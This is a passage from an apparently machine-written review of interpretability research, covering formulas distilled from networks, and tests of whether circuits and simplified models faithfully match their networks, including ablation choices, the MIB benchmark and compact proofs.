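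To test the idea without Pleiades, the team built a much simpler classifier. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 measurements, and kept the 11 most consistently useful. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of those 11 into a probability, then predicted who had the disease. The team trained it on 81 people and tested it on 25 from a different study. The table gives the probability that the classifier scores a random patient higher than a random healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

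| Measurements used | Score on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but the intervals are so wide that it may not be better than methylation. A test on people with Parkinson's disease gave 0.51, which suggests that the classifier doesn't simply detect any brain disease. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might still reflect how clinics collected or stored the blood. Only laboratory work can establish a biological cause.

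The simple classifier learned from patients' diagnoses rather than Pleiades' outputs, so it isn't strictly a symbolic distillation. Its success supports the hypothesis about fragment length but doesn't show how closely the classifier matches Pleiades. Training on diagnoses is an advantage for medicine, because the hypothesis can be right even if the account of Pleiades is incomplete.

The Alzheimer's study comes closest to a discovery about the world among the studies that looked inside networks for science. Cancer researchers already used fragment length, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically studied it in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers tried it first because of what they found inside the model. Goodfire says larger validation studies are under way.

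### Teaching chess to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether people can learn from a network by teaching them chess concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that represent chess concepts. They kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human play and that another network could learn from examples.

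Four grandmasters then worked on chess positions that illustrated these concepts and studied AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at solving such positions. The sample was small, and the players may have improved just by practising. Even so, this study measured what people had learned, while readers of the other studies must judge for themselves whether the formulas or features are understandable.

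Schut and colleagues taught the concepts to grandmasters through examples, much as chess players usually learn, without a formula or a circuit. This makes it hard to tell whether the grandmasters learned the network's concept or a similar one of their own, and they can't pass it on as easily as they could an equation.

Chess also shows why starting from human concepts can be limiting. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50–65%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", but the concepts might still be there in a form that is harder to read.

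### Short equations and understanding

A formula is easier to read than a network, but people can read an equation without understanding it. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, argue that researchers who discover equations from data often confuse reading with understanding. All 16 works they classify treat an equation as interpretable because it is sparse, meaning short and made of familiar functions. Only two also consider the physical mechanism behind it.

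One example is the equation u = λ₁F − λ₂F², where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. If F is the force on the end of a beam and u is how far the end moves, an engineer can recognise the first term as ordinary elastic bending and the second as the beam becoming stiffer, but only because the mechanics are already known. If F is instead the number of hours a student spends on revision and u is the test result, the same equation does not explain why the result first rises and then falls.

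In another example, an equation for a substance carried by a fluid has familiar terms for flow, diffusion and chemical reaction, plus a short fourth term that scientists can't interpret. A very long formula can be easier to interpret. The formula for the energy stored in a stretched material may contain many logarithms and exponentials, but researchers in the field still know what it represents.

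Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills in a measured part of a theory derived from those principles. By this standard, Kepler's laws became interpretable only about 70 years after he published them, when Newton derived them from his laws of motion and gravity.

The distilled formula for nuclear binding energy is more accurate than the 1935 formula, but each term in the older formula has a physical reason behind it, which makes it more useful to a physicist who wants to know why a nucleus is stable. The dark-matter formula is only partly explained. Adding up nearby mass makes obvious sense, but the dependence on the halo's own mass still needs a derivation.

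Rowan and Doostan use "mechanism" to mean the mechanism of the physical system, whereas circuit analysis looks for mechanisms in the network. Looking for mechanisms therefore doesn't necessarily make circuit analysis better for science. A complete circuit for the nuclear network would explain how the network turns a helix into a prediction, but it might not explain why protons and neutrons bind. The circuit would help a physicist only if some step in it corresponded to something in the nucleus, and researchers would need separate evidence for that correspondence.

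Their definition has the awkward consequence, which they accept, that a new basic principle can't be interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. More original discoveries are therefore less likely to qualify as interpretable at first. The definition is a reasonable account of explanation, but it would be a poor test of whether people have learned something. Astronomers knew more about planets after Kepler than before, even though nobody could yet explain why his laws held.

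### The case for formulas

Rowan and Doostan still see a use for short equations. A later theorist might derive one from basic principles, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, but would have little hope of deriving the exact function computed by a large network. A formula can therefore be connected to existing theory years after its discovery, and it gives theorists a definite result to try to derive.

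People can also check a formula without access to the network or the data. The distilled formula for binding energy gives about −26,000 keV for helium-4, which has two protons and two neutrons, but the real value is about 28,300 keV. A negative value would mean that helium-4 could fall apart by itself, so the formula can't be trusted for the lightest nuclei. Readers can also tell from the exponent of 20.3 alone that the dark-matter formula has a cut-off distance. Finding either fact in a trained network would take a series of experiments.

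Formulas are also easy to teach and reuse. A cosmologist can refit the seven constants in the dark-matter formula to another simulation and check whether its form still fits. Kitouni and colleagues cite other uses of symbolic regression in physics, including work on removing background from particle collisions and on the masses of black holes in spiral galaxies.

These advantages depend on having variables that people recognise, as the formulas for Qwen's layers showed. The halos came with masses and positions, so a formula could use them directly. In the Alzheimer's study, the hard part was finding out that fragment length was worth measuring, and researchers learned this by looking inside the network. A weighted sum of 11 measurements was then enough to test fragment length.

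## Tests of whether an explanation matches its network

Researchers usually test a distilled formula by substituting it for the component it describes, and they usually test a circuit by ablating the rest of the network. The result depends on the inputs, on what the researchers compare, and on what they substitute for the ablated parts.

### A formula that predicted better than its network

Tan and colleagues ran the substitution test on their network for the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection. They simulated one trajectory of 160,000 steps, trained the network on the first half and tested it on the second. Then they substituted three distilled formulas for the component that computes the dynamics. In one version, they also let the surrounding layers adjust to the formulas.

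| Model | Mean squared error, second half of the trajectory |
| --- | --- |
| Network | 8.18 |
| Formulas in place of the component | 15.65 |
| Formulas, after the other layers adjusted | 12.66 |

All three errors are small compared with the variance of the quantities the models predict, which is about 8,631. But on 200 new trajectories with random starting points, the ranking reversed, and both versions with formulas had a much lower average error than the network.

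Tan and colleagues suggest that the network overfitted its one trajectory and learned piecewise rules that fail elsewhere. The type of function probably matters too, since a ReLU network continues in straight lines beyond its data. The formula search could use only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so it could produce only polynomials. Lorenz's equations are polynomials, so the choice of operators supplied part of the answer.

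The errors in the table measure distance from the true motion, not from the network. If the network is off by 10 on a new input and the formula is off by 2, their outputs must differ by at least 8. A formula always disagrees with its network by at least the difference between their errors, so the more it outperforms the network on new data, the less accurately it must describe the network there. The dark-matter formula outperformed its network on the densest halos, so it too must differ from its network there.

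Similar errors don't prove agreement either, because the network's predictions could be too high where the formulas' are too low, or the reverse. On the original Lorenz trajectory, the typical errors (the square roots of the figures above) are 2.9 for the network and 4.0 for the formulas, so the typical disagreement between them could be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.8.

Someone who wants equations for convection, or plans to run the formulas instead of the network, should prefer the formulas. But someone deciding whether to trust the network needs an explanation that includes its mistakes. The formulas would be misleading for this purpose, because they do well on new trajectories where the network does badly. This person should score formulas against the network's own outputs, on inputs well outside the training data, and may need a longer formula from the Pareto front than a physicist would choose.

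### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Simplifying a network's internals can cause the same problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The second layer finds the most recent bracket that is still open. The team simplified this step by keeping only the directions in which the attention-controlling vectors varied most.

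With four directions, the simplified network made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly always right, but the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's. The main directions seem to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and to miss finer distinctions that the network needs for new patterns.

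By contrast, another simplification would have led anyone who relied on it to overestimate the network, as with the Lorenz formulas. The team forced the second layer to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, instead of spreading its attention over several. This version matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than in training. On those, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better.

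Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially for words that had appeared earlier in the code. In the worst case, simplifying one head cut agreement on those words to 75% for Java and 61% for the other languages. The gap did not appear on more deeply nested Java, so unfamiliar inputs don't always make the match worse.

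Friedman and colleagues think that choosing the directions from more varied data might help, although a rare or weakly represented feature could still be lost. The same concern applies to the formulas for Qwen's layers. Tan and colleagues used Wikipedia text to choose the directions, fit the formulas and measure perplexity, so their results don't show how the formulas would perform on code or conversation.

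### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuit for faithfulness (the circuit reproduces the behaviour by itself), completeness (it includes everything the network uses for the task) and minimality (it has no unnecessary parts). These three tests are now common.

A common faithfulness score is

(circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full network − everything ablated),

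where each term is the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, in logits. Suppose the full model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 4 logits, the circuit alone by 3.3, and the model with everything ablated by 0.5. The score is then 2.8/3.5, or 80%.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out a backup, for example when two components copy the same input and the circuit includes only one. Removing that component from both the circuit and the full network exposes the omission, because only the full network still has the backup. Wang and colleagues defined a circuit as complete if it behaves like the full network after any subset of the circuit's parts is removed from both. Their circuit's 26 attention heads have about 67 million subsets, so they could test only some of them. The test for minimality, which checks that every part is needed, also has to allow for backups. It counts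 a part as necessary if removing it worsens performance once certain other parts are gone.

A circuit can also score above 100%. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that a set of 79 heads kept about 60% of a model's preference for the right label, while a larger set of 189 scored higher than the intact model. Van Breda and Acar's circuit for logarithms also scored higher than its intact model. Such a circuit may leave out parts that weaken the behaviour.

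### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, which had originally scored 87%, and changed one choice at a time:

- Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. When they also respected the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, even though this version matches the original hypothesis best.
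- Replacing activations with those from another prompt, instead of an average over many prompts, generally lowered the score.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only those outside the circuit, also lowered it.

A circuit's score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name is 4 higher than for the wrong name on one prompt and 0.1 higher on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.05, or about 98%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

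Some of these differences arise from the choice of ablation method rather than from errors, because a circuit is correct only relative to a stated method. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the share of x's among the characters so far. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Ablating the connection by replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so it doesn't count as part of the circuit, but it does count if the ablation sets the activation to zero, because that destroys the position information. Three automatic methods had seemed to fail on this network because they used replacements from other inputs, while the reference circuit was defined using zeros. When the reference circuit was defined using the same replacements, all three methods recovered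 it perfectly.

The scores also varied widely between prompts, which Miller and colleagues consider a serious weakness. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) replies that agreement on one prompt is weak evidence that a circuit and a model use the same algorithm. A crude circuit may happen to give the right output for one input, and adding genuine parts may make that output worse while improving the overall match. This is a good reason not to judge a circuit by one prompt, but the average alone isn't enough either, because a circuit that is far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the rest can average 100%. Averaging the size of the mismatch on each prompt would prevent these errors from cancelling out.

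### When a better score picks the worse circuit

Search programs use faithfulness scores to choose between circuits, so a misleading score affects which circuits they find. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, then checked on new prompts which circuit gave the model's answer more often. Among circuits found by four automatic methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave the model's answer less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

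Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit gives the circuit unusual inputs, so a circuit's score partly depends on how well it handles them. When the team restored some of the model's normal signals in 100 cases, the preference reversed in 96. Because the team selected these cases, the result shows that distortion can cause the problem, but not how often it does.

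The harm depends on the ablation method. In one task, a model must complete a year so that it is later than another year in the sentence. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of variants of a published circuit for this task. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4% of pairs, and it matched the model's performance only 1.2 percentage points less well on average. When they used zeros instead, the worse circuit scored better in 53.4% of pairs, and the average gap was 25.5 points. This is a strong argument against using zeros, but a weaker one against using activations from other prompts. The check on new prompts also replaced activations outside the circuit, so it too is subject to distortion.

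A circuit can pass all these tests and still reveal little about its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition and science questions. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit. With a different search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits mostly contained the same MLP layers, which many tasks need.

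Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of any one example's circuit. The results also depended more on the search method than they should. For whole components, the circuits two methods found for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those one method found for different tasks (0.56).

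### The MIB benchmark

Different studies use different models, tasks and ablations, which makes their methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It fixes the prompts, the replacement activations and the scoring, and keeps some test data private. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and another tests methods for finding the variables of a proposed algorithm.

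To compare methods of finding circuits, the benchmark takes a series of circuits from each method, ranging from 0.1% to half of the model's connections. It plots faithfulness against circuit size and calculates two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the model. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases with any departure from the model's performance, and 0 is perfect.

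*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists results for the original methods and for entries to a public competition. The table shows the circuit-model distance for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Task | Random circuits | Best method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the right name | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.74 | 0.09 |
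| Easy science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Hard science questions | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The strongest of the original methods use gradients to simultaneously estimate the effect of patching each connection. Competition entries made further gains by combining several methods, or by discarding connections that helped on some samples and hurt on others. The distance score often had little room to improve. For a small Qwen model's answers about colours, for example, the best score improved from 0.05 to 0.04.

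These near-perfect distances are less impressive than they look, because circuits with more than a tenth of the model's connections make up 90% of the range of sizes. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing with fewer than 2% of the connections and everything with 2% or more. The area between its curve and 1 is only 0.02, even though every circuit below 2% is useless. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a score that gives small circuits more weight.

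The benchmark also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. On this model, a method's score is the probability that it ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. The best of the original methods scored 0.81, while random rankings scored 0.44. Patching connections one at a time, which measures each effect exactly instead of estimating it, scored only 0.28. This may be because separate effects don't predict what happens when many connections change together, though Mueller and colleagues also used fewer examples for this slow method.

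In the benchmark's section on algorithms, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons. The best method overall learns directions using the proposed algorithm as a guide. One proposed algorithm was addition with a carried 1. In Llama, interventions using the best method at the best layer produced the predicted answer 65% of the time, so carrying is at most a partial description of how the model adds. This fits the earlier circuit studies, which found little sign of carrying in large models.

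Mueller and colleagues take the clear differences between methods as evidence of real progress in the field. The results support this for finding the parts that matter to a behaviour, but provide much less evidence of progress in explaining those parts. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that circuit benchmarks such as MIB test how well methods locate a circuit, not how well they describe what its components do.

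### Simple baselines in models of cells

Sharkey and colleagues argue that interpretability methods should be compared fairly with simpler alternatives. Kendiukhov, who extracted the blood-cell program from scGPT, made such comparisons to test a more ambitious claim, that attention patterns in models of cells reveal which genes control which others. Kendiukhov ran 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests on scGPT and a similar model, Geneformer, across four cell types.

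If strong attention from gene A to gene B means that A controls B, then it should help predict whether B responds when biologists switch A off. But simple facts about B, such as how active it is and how much its activity varies between cells, predicted B's response better than attention did. Highly variable genes tend to respond to almost any disturbance. Across 559,720 pairs of observations, adding attention to these facts lowered the prediction score by 0.0004, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

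Ablation gave a similar result. Kendiukhov removed up to 50 of Geneformer's 324 attention heads, choosing those whose attention best matched known gene regulation. This did not significantly harm the model's predictions of how genes respond, but removing 20 random heads did. Removing the chosen heads still changed the model's raw outputs 23 times as much as removing random ones.

In one late layer of Geneformer, however, attention kept 97% of its match with known gene regulation after Kendiukhov controlled for genes that tend to be active together. The models may also store knowledge about regulation in a form that attention doesn't reveal, so the audit is evidence against extracting that knowledge from attention but doesn't show that the models lack it.

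### Interactions between parts

Kendiukhov's audit also found a problem with patching components one at a time. Because components can back each other up, their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. Kendiukhov compared the two in 16 cases, all in models of cells. In ten, the gap was larger than measurement noise could explain, and in the median case it was at least 72.5% of the joint effect. A ranking of components by their separate effects can therefore be badly wrong, though the size of the problem may differ in language models.

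Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that scoring heads one at a time in GPT-2 small ranked the backup heads for outputting a name above the main ones, 0.74 to 0.14. They then patched earlier components while holding various later ones at their normal values, which gave the backups less chance to compensate. This raised the main heads' score to 1.16 and lowered the backups' to 0.60.

They used this idea to build a search method that patches groups of components together. They added two tests, which measure how much removing the circuit harms the behaviour and how much of that harm is specific to the task. On MIB's public test data, their circuits beat those from a strong recent method on both tests and on circuit-model distance. This is the most constructive reply to the critics, since it treats backups and shared components as problems that better methods can solve. However, the method finds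 circuits without explaining them.

### Compact proofs

All the tests so far use a sample of inputs, so an explanation could still fail on other inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) instead turned explanations into proofs of lower bounds on a network's accuracy. They studied small one-layer transformers that output the largest number in a list.

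The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and each extra number multiplies the total by 64. An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the explanation is that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can then take each possible largest number, calculate from the weights how strongly the network copies it, and work out the most that smaller numbers could interfere. If the copying signal is stronger than the interference even in the worst case, the program has proved the network right for a whole group of lists without running the network on them.

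The result is a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy, which holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the program computes it from the network's actual weights. A bad explanation gives a bound far below the true accuracy or needs a long calculation, so the proof measures both the explanation's accuracy and its simplicity. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. Wu and colleagues used this method to compare explanations of group multiplication.

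The main obstacle is small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 tiny effects, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If they are independent, their total is usually between about −0.1 and 0.1. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the wrong way, which would make the total error 1. In a larger network, these allowances build up from step to step until the bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating typical behaviour instead of proving worst-case guarantees, which would make the method easier to scale but give up the certainty that makes it attractive. Even for these tiny networks, they had little success in shortening one part of the proof, and they learned nothing substantially new from the proofs about how the networks work.

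### Failure modes and the tests that expose them

| Failure | Test that exposes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A formula leaves out the network's mistakes | Compare the formula with the network's outputs on new inputs, not only with the truth | Lorenz system |
| A formula fits a few chance errors | Check its unusual predictions on new questions | Llama's multiplication |
| A simplified model matches only on familiar inputs | Use new structures, greater depths or other kinds of data | Bracket matching |
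| A circuit outperforms its network | Penalise scores above 100% as well as below | In-context learning |
| A circuit leaves out backups | Remove the same parts from the circuit and the full network | Choosing the right name |
| A score depends on the ablation method | Repeat the test with other replacement values, and with connections instead of whole components | Choosing the right name |
| A circuit serves many tasks | Remove it and measure the damage to other tasks | Shared MLP layers |
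| Separate effects hide interactions | Patch parts together and compare the result with the sum of their separate effects | Models of cells |
| A network contains information it doesn't use | Swap the information and see whether the output changes | Energy of a pendulum |
| A simple property explains the apparent knowledge | Compare with a baseline that doesn't use the network | Gene regulation |
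| A flexible method can fit any algorithm | Try it on a network with random weights | Unrestricted alignment maps |
| An explanation fails on inputs outside the sample | Prove a bound that covers every input | Largest number in a list |
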